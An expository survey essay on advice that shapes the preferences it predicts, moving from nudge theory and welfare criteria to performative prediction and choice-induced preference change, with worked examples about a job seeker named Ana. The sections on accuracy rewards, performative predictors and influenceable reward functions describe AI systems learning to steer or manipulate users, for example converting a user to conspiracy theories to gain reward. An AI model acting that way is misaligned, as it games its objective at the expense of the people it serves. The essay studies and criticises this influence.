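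In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (2017), the economist Robert Sugden replies that Sunstein has misdescribed what happens to Thomas. On Sugden's account, Thomas's preferences depend on the frame all along, so he favours the operation when he thinks about its benefits and opposes it when he thinks about its risks. The doctor does not replace one preference with another. Thomas's judgement of what makes him better off depends on the frame in the same way, so the doctor cannot use it to choose a frame.

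Sugden adds that Thomas's contentment may not last. Shortly before the operation, he might look at a medical website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. Sunstein's example assumes that Thomas's view becomes fixed once the doctor has spoken. That assumption looks doubtful, given how quickly the shift in students' ratings faded in the job-offer experiments by Simon and colleagues. Even if Thomas stayed content, Sugden's first objection would stand, because we could not tell from two lasting but opposite judgements which advice was better.

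The two men also disagree about how many people resemble Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, large or small, and 70% said they did. Sugden replies that this is a very low threshold, and that opening the question with "Many people believe" was itself a nudge. He would rather count the people who use devices that restrict their own choices. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a button to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week. Such counts are better evidence, though they miss anyone who wants help but never presses the button.

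### Preferences cleaned of error

If Thomas's actual judgements conflict, perhaps a better-informed, clearer-headed Thomas would have just one. Thaler and Sunstein wrote that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, takes this to mean that advice should satisfy a person's latent preferences, the stable ones supposed to lie beneath errors, biases and ignorance.

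Some economists have tried to calculate them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a method by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers conflict. The doctor uses them to estimate how far the patient exaggerates losses and misjudges probabilities. She then removes those two effects from the model and picks the treatment the corrected model ranks highest. A preference model could process Ana's record in the same way and present the result as what she "really" wants.

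Infante and colleagues accept that this can work when there is an independent way to identify a mistake. If two energy firms sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive tariff, that is almost certainly a mistake. But many inconsistencies can't be checked this way. In one experiment, students who had just been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Already having the mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

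Infante and colleagues argue that economists who clean up preferences in this way picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. These economists explain the shell's errors in detail, but not where the inner agent gets its preferences or why these should be consistent.

To test this picture, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his information, attention, reasoning or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts do not settle which is better for him overall, he can take whichever is in front without making an error in reasoning. So even a perfect reasoner's choice may depend on how the options are presented. If rationality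 required a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and there would be little reason to call it Joe's.

Sugden also accuses Thaler and Sunstein of inferring bad choices from bad results. They point out that obesity causes heart disease and early death, and conclude that many Americans must be choosing their diets badly, but they identify no error in any particular person's reasoning. Someone who knows the risks and still chooses cake may be unwise without having a hidden preference for fruit.

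Latent preferences may still exist in some cases. If Ana has misread the pension terms, her system can correct her, and what she then prefers is a reasonable guide to what she wanted all along. But the critique shows that correcting every such error may still leave her with a preference that depends on which job the system described first.

Fabian and Dold look for stable preferences in a person's history instead. They call a preference "agentic" if it has grown out of trying to become a certain kind of person, noticing how that feels, and adjusting. Someone who wants to be an astronaut might keep skipping the gym but love a course in astrochemistry, and gradually learn that research suits her better. Such preferences should vary less with the wording of a question. If Ana has spent years learning that she works well without a manager, her adviser has good reason to count that preference.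 But she may have learned just as thoroughly that money worries make her miserable, and then her adviser could not use this standard to choose between the jobs either.

### Welfare without the person's own verdict

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended cleaning up preferences in a 2012 book. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), he accepts that the practice relies on an imaginary rational agent and proposes to do without one. On his view, an adviser needs only rules of thumb about what is usually good for people. A cafeteria manager can put the fruit at the front without supposing that any customer secretly prefers it, because fruit is healthier than chocolate mousse, health is good for people, and mousse has no other generally important benefit that fruit lacks.

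Hausman reads Sunstein as already partly accepting this position. Sunstein writes that the "lodestar" is people's own judgements, but then adds that the lodestar is welfare and that people's judgements are a good, if imperfect, test of it. Hausman argues that if these judgements are only evidence about welfare, Sunstein needs some other account of what makes people better off.

Rules of thumb can settle some versions of Thomas's case. If the operation greatly improved his chance of survival with only minor drawbacks, the doctor could recommend it on that ground, even if Thomas would also have agreed with the opposite advice. Ana's case is harder because each job has a generally important benefit that the other lacks, a situation that Hausman's argument about fruit and mousse excludes. He admits that his rules avoid the hard questions about what well-being consists of, and he relies on nudges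 being weak enough for people to ignore. His rules are therefore a better guide to what a system should warn people about than to which of two good careers it should recommend.

Another option is to measure welfare directly, such as by asking people in each kind of job how satisfied they are. The economist Douglas Bernheim thinks such measures have serious conceptual problems. A practical problem is that, as Infante and colleagues point out, people's judgements of how their lives are going depend on what they happen to be thinking about. Ana might rate her life highly just after thinking about her salary and poorly just after thinking about her manager, so her ratings would have the same fault as the preference they were meant to replace.

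Sunstein also suggests looking at what informed people usually choose when they have to make an active choice. A doctor could find out what patients decide after hearing about both the benefits and the risks, which would be useful, especially if nearly all of them decided the same way. But if 60% chose the operation, the doctor still couldn't tell from that whether Thomas should have it.

Sunstein has not withdrawn his concession. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), he and the philosopher L. A. Paul call the criterion indeterminate for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy either way. They say only that it is "possible" that welfare-based standards will settle such cases.

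### A rule that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, take a more cautious approach, which needs no theory of welfare and no hidden preferences. They call x better than y for a person only if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any admissible frame. In symbols, let X be a set of options, d a frame, and C(X, d) the options the person would be willing to choose from X in that frame. Then:

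x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d), for every admissible pair (X, d) in which X contains both x and y.

Suppose Ana's system can describe either pay or freedom first, and the order changes how much she cares about freedom. Her weight on pay is 1.7 in either order, but her weight on freedom is 1.2 when the system starts with pay and 2.2 when it starts with freedom. The jobs and the $1,000 raise are the same as before, and Ana always takes the job with the highest score.

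| Ana's options | She takes, if pay comes first | She takes, if freedom comes first | Verdict of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-paid job or freer job | Well-paid job | Freer job | None |
| Well-paid job with the raise, or freer job | Well-paid job with the raise | Freer job | None |
| Well-paid job with or without the raise | With the raise | With the raise | Better with the raise |
| Freer job or third offer | Freer job | Freer job | Freer job is better |

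The rule gives clear verdicts where Ana's preferences are settled, but none where the system's presentation produces her preferences. Hájek and Rabinowicz get a similar pattern from several permissible rankings, but their rankings are reasonable ways to weigh pay against freedom, whereas the weights here are only what a description happens to produce. So when the rule gives no verdict, Ana's choices don't settle which job is better for her, though one still could be.

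Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule's verdicts never form a cycle, however inconsistent a person's choices are. They also prove that no other rule of this kind can give more verdicts without sometimes overruling a choice. If Ana would take a job in some admissible frame, the rule never ranks another job on the same list above it. A cleverer formula therefore can't produce more verdicts if the system must respect every admissible choice. To give more verdicts on the first row of the table, the system has to ignore one of Ana's choices or use a standard other than choice.

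Ignoring a choice is sometimes justified. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices in which people misunderstand their options, such as those of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. If one of Thomas's doctors had misquoted the death rate, they would exclude the choice he made on that advice, and the rule could then favour the other option. But if both doctors gave correct figures and differed only in emphasis, neither choice rests on a clear mistake.

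The doctor could ask Thomas which description he would rather decide from. Bernheim and Rangel reply that his answer would be another choice, and someone would still have to explain why it should outrank the others. Adding his answer to the evidence can remove verdicts but never create one. It might still be useful in practice, since a patient who asks to hear the risks first has told the doctor something about how he wants to decide.

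A recommendation can give Ana new information as well as frame her options, for example by telling her something she didn't know about the freer firm's pension. The rule treats her choices as conflicting only if she had the same information each time.

### Weighing past and future selves

Pettigrew thinks the adviser should combine a person's preferences at different times instead of picking one time. He first considers a simpler fix, requiring the person's approval both before and after a nudge, but rejects it because of a second story about adoption. In this story, he slightly prefers becoming a parent to remaining childless, and values both lives highly. If he adopts, he will value his life much less, but still think it better than being childless would have been. He would approve of the nudge to adopt at both times, yet it would leave him with a life he values far less than he had valued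 being childless.

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves. Each self assigns a value to each possible life, and the person chooses by a weighted average of those values. In his example, the present self gets three-quarters of the weight and the future self one-quarter. A nudge is legitimate if these averages favour it both before and after it happens.

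In the second story, the man now values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. After adopting, he would value parenthood at 12. The weighted average for adopting is therefore ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. If he stays childless, his values do not change, so the average is 120. By this method, he should not adopt, which Pettigrew thinks is the right result.

In the first story, the present self values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, and the self who had adopted would value parenthood at 128. With three quarters of the weight on the present self, the average for adopting is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying childless. Pettigrew accepts that this makes the nudge legitimate, although he began by treating that verdict as a mistake. The verdict reverses only if the present self gets more than about 97% of the weight. But in the second story, the method recommends adopting whenever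 the present self gets more than about 93%, so no single pair of weights gives both of the answers he started with. He can reply that the weights may differ between the stories, since he allows people to give less weight to future selves they do not recognise.

The method can compare cases that the "as judged by themselves" standard leaves undecided. Each of Thomas's two possible future selves approves of the decision he made, but one might value his life at 80 and the other at 60. The adviser would have to put those values on a common scale, which is difficult when the two selves have different outlooks.

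The main objection is that rationality hardly constrains the weights in Pettigrew's method, as Burri (2022) points out in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*. One example in the book, where Pettigrew developed the method, is Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that once retired he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit, partly because he is psychologically closer to his present self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits, though it seems at least as reasonable to give more weight to her more generous future self. Pettigrew's method allows either answer, so it gives her little guidance.

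The same thing could happen to Ana. Suppose she now values the well-paid job at 12 and the freer one at 10. If she took the freer job, she would come to value it at 16 and would still value the well-paid one at 12. With three-quarters of the weight on her present self, the freer job averages 11.5, which is below the well-paid job's 12, but with equal weights it averages 13. Her system would have to set the weights before it could recommend a job.

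Ana may not have chosen any weights herself. Pettigrew recognises that people sometimes have not yet settled their weights, or even the values that the weights apply to. He says that whether a nudge is legitimate in such cases depends on what kind of paternalist one is. People who think a government may steer citizens towards better ends than their own can sometimes approve of the nudge. An adviser who wants only to help Ana reach her own ends can't judge the nudge by ends she has not yet formed.

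## Formal models of advice that changes the preference it predicts

If Ana's preference depends partly on her system's advice, forecasting it requires information about how she reacts to advice as well as a record of her past choices. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have modelled such situations. Their models can identify exactly when a forecast of her preference is ill-defined, and they show what a system learns to do when its developers reward it for accurate forecasts. None of them shows which job Ana should end up preferring, because each takes the aim of the advice as given.

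### Three ways Ana might react to advice

A is again the well-paid job and B the freer one. Ana's chance of ending up preferring A is a single number, even if nobody knows it, as long as it stays the same whatever the system recommends. If it depends on the recommendation, nobody can say how likely she is to prefer A without specifying what the system will recommend. The table gives three examples.

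| Ana's reaction to advice | Chance she ends up preferring A if the system recommends A | Chance she ends up preferring A if the system recommends B | Which recommendations confirm themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| She leans towards A | 0.9 | 0.7 | Only A |
| She is suggestible | 0.8 | 0.3 | Both |
| She is contrary | 0.4 | 0.7 | Neither |

Here a recommendation confirms itself if, after hearing it, Ana is more likely than not to prefer the job it names. When she leans towards A, recommending B leaves only a 30% chance that she will prefer B. When she is suggestible, recommending A gives an 80% chance that she will prefer A, and recommending B gives a 70% chance that she will prefer B. When she is contrary, she will probably prefer whichever job was not recommended.

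Agreement after advice doesn't prove that the advice caused it. If 100 people lean towards A as Ana does and none of them reacts against advice, 70 would prefer A and 10 would prefer B whatever the system recommended, and 20 would prefer whichever job it recommended. Among 100 suggestible people, the figures would be 30, 20 and 50. Among 100 contrary people, if none of them follows advice, 40 would prefer A regardless, 30 would prefer B regardless and 30 would prefer whichever job the system did not recommend.

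Even when advice has a strong influence overall, many people would end up with the same preference whatever they were advised. The term "ill-defined" fits only the preferences of people whom the advice sways. Nobody can tell whether Ana is one of them, because after hearing one recommendation, she can't go back and hear a different one first. The numbers also don't show whether the advice gives her a preference or replaces one she already had.

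### Why accuracy rewards influence

Suppose that suggestible Ana would have a 55% chance of preferring A without advice, and that the developers count a recommendation as correct if she ends up preferring the job it names. Recommending A is then correct 80% of the time and recommending B 70% of the time, so a system that maximises accuracy recommends A. If it had predicted A without telling her, it would have been right only 55% of the time, so the other 25 percentage points come from influencing her.

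In this example, advice moves Ana by 25 points in either direction, so her slight initial lean towards A decides which recommendation scores higher. But suppose the system had better arguments for B, so that she had a 70% chance of preferring A after hearing "A" and a 20% chance after hearing "B". Recommending A would then be correct 70% of the time and recommending B 80%. The system would recommend B because Ana is easier to move towards B, even though she would have been more likely to prefer A without advice.

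If the developers train the system to repeat the kinds of recommendation that users later agreed with, it will learn to favour persuasive recommendations along with well-matched ones, even if nobody designed it to manipulate her.

With contrary Ana, a system whose recommendation is also its forecast can be right at most 40% of the time, by recommending A. If it instead recommended B while privately forecasting A, its forecast would be right 70% of the time, but it would be strange to call the recommendation sincere.

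### Announcing a probability

The system might avoid some of this trouble by announcing a probability instead of naming a job. Suppose it tells Ana that she will prefer A with probability q. After she hears this, the actual probability that she will prefer A is R(q). The announcement is correct if R(q) = q.

To apply this to the table, suppose that announcing 100% has the same effect as recommending A, announcing 0% has the same effect as recommending B, and Ana's reaction changes linearly between the two. For suggestible Ana, R(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q, so the correct announcement is 60%. For contrary Ana, R(q) = 0.7 − 0.3q, so the correct announcement is about 54%. The system can make a correct public forecast even for someone who tends to reject whatever it recommends.

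This is a small instance of a result from economics. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing a forecast changes what people do. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a published forecast can still come true, and Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts that year. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work, gives a simple version of the proof. In a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal.

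The proof requires that R has no jumps. Suppose contrary Ana notices only whether the forecast is above 50%. Her chance of preferring A is 40% if it is and 70% if it isn't, so no forecast can be correct. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) similarly found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

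There can also be more than one correct forecast. If R(q) = 3q² − 2q³, a forecast of 0%, 50% or 100% would be correct once announced. A forecaster who knew everything about Ana's reactions could truthfully tell her either that she was certain to prefer A or that she was certain to prefer B. This seems the clearest sense in which a forecast of her preference could be ill-defined, and the theorem gives the forecaster no way to choose among the correct forecasts.

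Much depends on the shape of R, which modellers usually assume. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes two shapes. Under "drift", the real probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. Under "reversion", a confident forecast pushes the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. With the paper's formula for reversion, if the probability is 90% beforehand, announcing it lowers it to about 64%. Ana's adviser would need to know which pattern she follows, and her past choices reveal this only if the record includes the advice she received.

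### Why Ana need not accept a correct forecast

In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), the brain researcher Donald MacKay argued that even a perfect forecast of a choice need not bind the person who hears it. His argument applies to Ana as follows.

1. On Monday, a scientist examines Ana's brain and correctly works out that she will sign for A if nobody tells her the forecast.
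2. If Ana came to believe the forecast, her brain would be in a different state from the one the scientist examined.
3. So the forecast might no longer be correct once she believed it.
4. The scientist could allow for this and find a forecast that would be correct if she believed it.
5. But that forecast assumes that she believes it, so she would not necessarily be making a mistake if she rejected it.

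MacKay's *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970) says that such a forecast lacks a claim to "unconditional assent", meaning agreement to which people are logically committed once they accept the theory and data behind a claim. Everybody who accepts the theory and data behind an astronomer's date for the next eclipse is committed to agreeing with it. Onlookers who keep quiet are committed to agreeing with the scientist's forecast in the same way, but Ana is not.

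If suggestible Ana believes the forecast that she has a 60% chance of preferring A, the forecast is correct. If she dismisses it as if she had heard nothing, her chance stays at 55%, so she was right to dismiss it.

The argument applies only when believing the forecast would affect the choice. If the system tells Ana that she will decline the clearly worse third offer, she will decline it whether or not she believes the system. The argument also doesn't rule out the omniscient designer whom Buchanan attacked, provided the designer keeps its forecasts secret. It also seems too weak to establish free will by itself. A simple program that prints 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, would falsify every forecast of its output that it received, and nobody would call it free. But the argument does give Ana a good reason not to treat a forecast of her own unsettled preference as a fact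 she has to accept.

### Stable and optimal predictors

Computer scientists took up the problem much later. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default might charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

Machine learning normally looks for the model with the smallest average error, or risk, on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. Write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people generate once the model is in use. They then distinguish two goals:

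- A **stable** predictor θ* has the smallest risk of any model on the data D(θ*) that it brings about itself.
- An **optimal** predictor has the smallest risk when each model faces the data that it would bring about.

A stable predictor has the lowest error on data from people it has influenced, while an optimal predictor has the lowest error when each predictor is tested on data from the people that predictor would influence.

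Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics can describe job seekers. Suppose half of them have records that favour pay and half have records that favour freedom. Without a forecast, 70% of the pay group and 30% of the freedom group would take A. The system announces a forecast above 50% to the pay group and one equally far below 50% to the freedom group. For every ten points the forecast is above or below 50%, people's real chance of taking A moves two points in the same direction.

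If the system first announces 70% to the pay group, 74% of them take A. The developers retrain it on the new data, so it announces 74%, and 74.8% take A. Further retraining brings the forecast to 75%, and exactly 75% take A. This predictor is stable because retraining it on the resulting data no longer changes its forecast.

But the stable predictor does not minimise error. Its average squared error is 0.188, compared with 0.183 for the optimal predictor, which shows the pay group a prediction of 83% although only about 77% of them then take A. Exaggerating makes the stated odds less accurate, but it also moves people closer to certainty, which makes their choices easier to predict. A developer who minimised error would therefore prefer a system that overstated how strongly people favoured a job.

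Retraining reaches a stable predictor when small changes in the model cause small enough changes in behaviour and the measure of error meets certain technical conditions. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal predictors are close to each other. Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. If contrary Ana reacts only to whether the forecast is above 50%, a forecast of 70% makes the actual probability 40%, and a forecast of 40% makes it 70%, so retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever.

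Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that a system can reduce its error by learning, which means fitting people's current behaviour better, or by steering, which means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They compare stable predictors to echo chambers, because nothing in the data challenges the model's predictions. A long record of correct forecasts about Ana is therefore weak evidence that the system has learned her preferences, unless somebody has also checked what people do when they don't see the forecasts.

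In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) strengthens Grunberg and Modigliani's old result. He proves that a system that may randomise can efficiently find forecasts that are right on average, even if people's reactions have jumps. For example, Contrary Ana's preference jumps at 50%. The system could announce 50% to a third of the people like her, and 70% of that group would then prefer A. It could announce 50.1% to the rest, and 40% of them would prefer A. Overall, half would prefer A, so the forecasts would be almost exactly right on average, though neither would be correct for the people who heard it.

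Perdomo also proves that such forecasts can match people's behaviour on average while explaining none of the differences between people. With the reaction curve that had three correct forecasts, for example, telling everyone 50% would be correct but useless for predicting anybody's choice. Telling everyone 100% would also be correct and would leave no error, so it is the better forecast if the aim is accuracy. But it would lead everyone to choose A, and accuracy is a bad reason to do that.

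The same mathematics can serve different aims, so somebody still has to decide which to use. A developer can reward a system for predictions that match outcomes or for making people choose A. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) shows how to build one predictor that encodes the best decisions for many competing aims. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, also separates the need for accuracy from the wish to influence outcomes.

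### Recommenders that move tastes

Performative prediction usually doesn't specify how a forecast changes people, but research on online recommendations often makes more specific assumptions. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents a person's taste and each item as arrows of length one. The person's liking for an item is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When the system shows her an item, her taste moves towards it if she likes it and away if she dislikes it. The stronger the liking or dislike, the further her taste moves at first.

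If p is the person's taste, q is the item and η is how easily tastes change, the new taste points in the direction of p + η(p·q)q, where p·q is her liking for the item. For example, if Ana's liking for articles about freelance work starts at 0.1 and η is 0.5, her liking will be above 0.98 after the system has shown her ten such articles.

Maximising how much people like what they see is therefore almost trivial in this model, because the system only has to find something a person likes slightly and keep recommending it. Dean and Morgenstern consider this an unsatisfying goal and propose keeping people's tastes close to where they started. Always recommending the item closest to someone's initial taste does not achieve this, because the taste still drifts towards that item. But if the catalogue is varied enough and people become less sensitive over time, the system can do so by choosing at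 random from a mix of items whose effects roughly cancel out.

Keeping Ana's tastes where they started is also a decision about what is good for her. It would protect her from manipulation, but it might prevent her from discovering that she enjoys freelance work. The model also fits constructed preferences badly. In it, someone whose liking for an item is exactly zero stays at zero however often she sees the item. But if people construct preferences while choosing, those without a firm attitude should be among the easiest to influence.

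Other models give different results because they make different assumptions. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, assume that tastes move towards whatever the system recommends, but that the system treats them as fixed. They find that the system can still learn what people like under certain conditions, but that it can polarise its users if it experiments less and concentrates on what already seems to work. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, assume that people's tastes depend on everything they have chosen before. In their model, no sequence of menus can produce certain patterns of choice, for instance because people strongly dislike the most profitable content. Experiments and field data are needed to determine which of these models describes Ana.

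### Rewards that a machine can change

Developers often train AI systems with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action the system might take. If the reward depends on what a person wants, the system may be able to increase its reward by changing what the person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the person's mental state determines the reward function, and the system's actions can change that state.

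In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he hates at first. If its developers score each action by what Bob wants at that moment, the system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so the system gains 100 points each time it shows him another. It breaks even over two steps and is 100 points ahead over three, so it will learn to convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders which maximise clicks over time have roughly this aim.

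Planning less far ahead helps only in some cases. Misleading headlines attract clicks today but make readers distrust the site later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will use them, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Scoring the system by what the person wanted at the start also leaves it with an incentive to influence them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. A system scored by his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him in that life. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system would be rewarded for keeping him one.

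They compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits influence that seems undesirable or makes the system too cautious. The most cautious objective allows the system to act only if the person, in every mental state they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. For suggestible Ana, this would probably rule out recommending either job, because an Ana who had come to prefer the other job could object. The rule resembles Bernheim and Rangel's, which ranks neither job above the other when her choices conflict.

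The most important point for Ana is that good and bad influence can produce the same numbers. Suppose Bob's system showed him classical music instead, which he hated at first and later loved. The points could be exactly the same, but many people would be glad the system had persisted. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics may not determine which influence is acceptable, even when a system knows every preference a person could have and how each would arise.

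Part of what is missing may be people's attitudes toward the influence itself, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. Ana might be happy to have her mind changed by new facts about a pension but not by flattery. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent such attitudes directly. Adding them would help when Ana's attitudes are settled, but she may have no settled view about how much a machine should influence her career, and the machine might influence that view too.

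### Choosing one's own outlook

In the models so far, something outside the person changes her preferences. In the model in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), people instead choose their own worldviews, which then shape how they judge their experiences. They differ in "mindset flexibility", which determines how much weight they give to their present worldview and how much to the one they expect to have.

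In an online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues write the person's aim as maximising

(1 − λ) × (value judged by the new outlook) + λ × (value judged by the present outlook),

where λ is the weight on the present outlook. Take the numbers that illustrated Pettigrew's method: Ana values the well-paid job at 12 and the freer one at 10, but would value the freer one at 16 from an outlook centred on freedom. If she keeps her present outlook and takes the well-paid job, she gets 12. If she adopts the new outlook and takes the freer job, she gets 10λ + 16(1 − λ). This is more than 12 whenever λ is below two-thirds. So with the same jobs and the same present values, a flexible Ana would change her outlook and an inflexible one would not.

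Pettigrew offers this kind of weighted average as a standard, while Bernheim and colleagues use it to explain what people do. In a simple version with two possible actions and outlooks on a scale from 0 to 1, they show that a person always does best by moving to one end of the scale. Which end she chooses depends on whether she starts above or below a threshold. An adviser who shifted Ana's starting point slightly could therefore greatly change the outlook she adopted.

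This theory comes closest to Chang's picture of people who decide what to stand for, although Ana adopts the new outlook because she expects to benefit from it, not because she commits herself to it. It also assumes that she already has an outlook that puts a value on each job, and that she can foresee how she would judge the jobs after changing it. If so, a system that knew her λ could predict which outlook she would adopt, but it could not determine from λ whether adopting it would be wise.

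## Experiments on whether choosing changes what people like

The formal models of advice all include some rule for how a person's preferences change. Psychologists have tried to observe these changes, usually by asking people to choose between posters, snacks or faces and measuring how much they like each one before and after. Their results are relevant to the second premise of the argument about Ana, that she forms part of her preference by choosing.

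The classic evidence comes from asking people about the same options in different ways. With the two bets that Rizzo describes, for instance, people tend to put a higher price on one but choose the other, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal. This suggests that people work out each answer separately when asked, instead of taking both answers from one ranking.

In a 2003 paper, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, and to say whether they would pay it for goods such as wine or a computer keyboard. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with high numbers offered much more than those with low numbers, but students generally still offered more for the better of two similar goods. The researchers called this "coherent arbitrariness" because an irrelevant number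 influenced the amounts, which nevertheless fitted together sensibly. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, cite two later papers that question how robust such effects are.

These findings suggest that people form an answer when asked for one. They do not show whether choosing something then changes how much people like it.

### The free-choice experiment and its flaw

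The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the standard test in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's usually falls. Psychologists call the rise plus the fall the spread. They traditionally attributed it to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel after choosing something with flaws or rejecting something with good features. On this theory, people relieve the discomfort by thinking better of what they chose and worse of what they rejected.

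More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen's *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* showed that the experiment produces a spread even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose Ana's true liking is 6 for one poster and 5 for another on a ten-point scale. Her ratings are slightly random, and the first time she rates the posters, she happens to give both 5.5. The researcher treats them as tied and asks her to choose. Because she likes the first poster more, she picks it 80% of the time. When she rates the posters again, she gives them 6 and 5 on average, whichever one she picked.

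| Ana picks | How often | Change in the first poster's rating | Change in the second poster's rating | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First poster | 80% | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Second poster | 20% | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The average spread is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 points, even though Ana's liking for each poster hasn't changed. Her choice is evidence of a difference that her first ratings missed, so the poster she chose is usually the one whose rating was going to rise, and the poster she rejected is usually the one whose rating was going to fall. Chen and Risen proved that this happens whenever ratings and choices both reflect people's likings and the ratings contain some error.

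Earlier researchers often used a control group that rated the items twice without choosing, but this did not solve the problem. They could not tell which item people in that group would have picked, so they measured how far the item with the higher first rating pulled ahead. Among the choosers, they excluded anyone who had picked the item with the lower first rating, about a quarter of the group. The control group therefore still included people whose ratings were likely to move the other way, while most such people had been removed from the choosers.

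The same mistake can occur in studies without ratings. In a study by Egan, Santos and Bloom, four-year-olds chose between two items they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected item and a third. They chose the rejected item only 37% of the time. The researchers had expected 50% if the children's preferences had not changed, so they concluded that rejecting the item had made it less appealing. But three items, A, B and C, can be ranked in six ways, and a child who picks A over B probably has one of the three rankings that put A above B. In two of those three, C is also above B. Children whose preferences never changed would therefore pick B only about a third of the time, which is close to the observed 37%.

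To correct for this, Chen and Risen had a control group rate the items twice before choosing. If Ana were in this group, her average spread would still be 0.6, and her choice could not have caused it because she had not yet made it. If choosing adds a quarter of a point to her rating of the poster she picks and takes a quarter of a point off the other, the average spread in the usual experiment would be 1.1. Subtracting the control group's 0.6 leaves 0.5, the change that choosing caused.

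Chen and Risen tried this with 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the two they had put seventh and ninth in the first ranking. The spread was 2.20 places when students chose before the second ranking and 1.75 when they chose after it, a difference small enough to be chance. With the older comparison, the same data would have given a statistically significant effect. They then ran a second experiment with 100 students, who knew they would receive the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 places when students chose before the second ranking and 0.94 when they chose after it. A difference that large would arise about 6% of the time if choosing had no effect, so this was weak evidence of a real change.

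### How much survives the correction

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people whose preferences never changed and ran them through the standard experiment 10,000 times. The simulated people's ratings spread clearly apart after close choices and hardly at all after easy ones. Supporters of dissonance theory had long cited this pattern as evidence, because hard choices should cause more discomfort. The simulation shows that the pattern can also arise for statistical reasons. If Ana first rates two items 9 and 3, her choice between them adds almost nothing to what the researcher already knows about her preferences.

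Izuma and Murayama also combined four results from experiments that had corrected for the problem. They measured the effect by d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary. The corrected experiments gave a d of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected ones.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that had all used some correction, with 2,191 participants in total. They found an effect size of d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that publication bias produced it. This is good evidence that something about choosing changes people's ratings.

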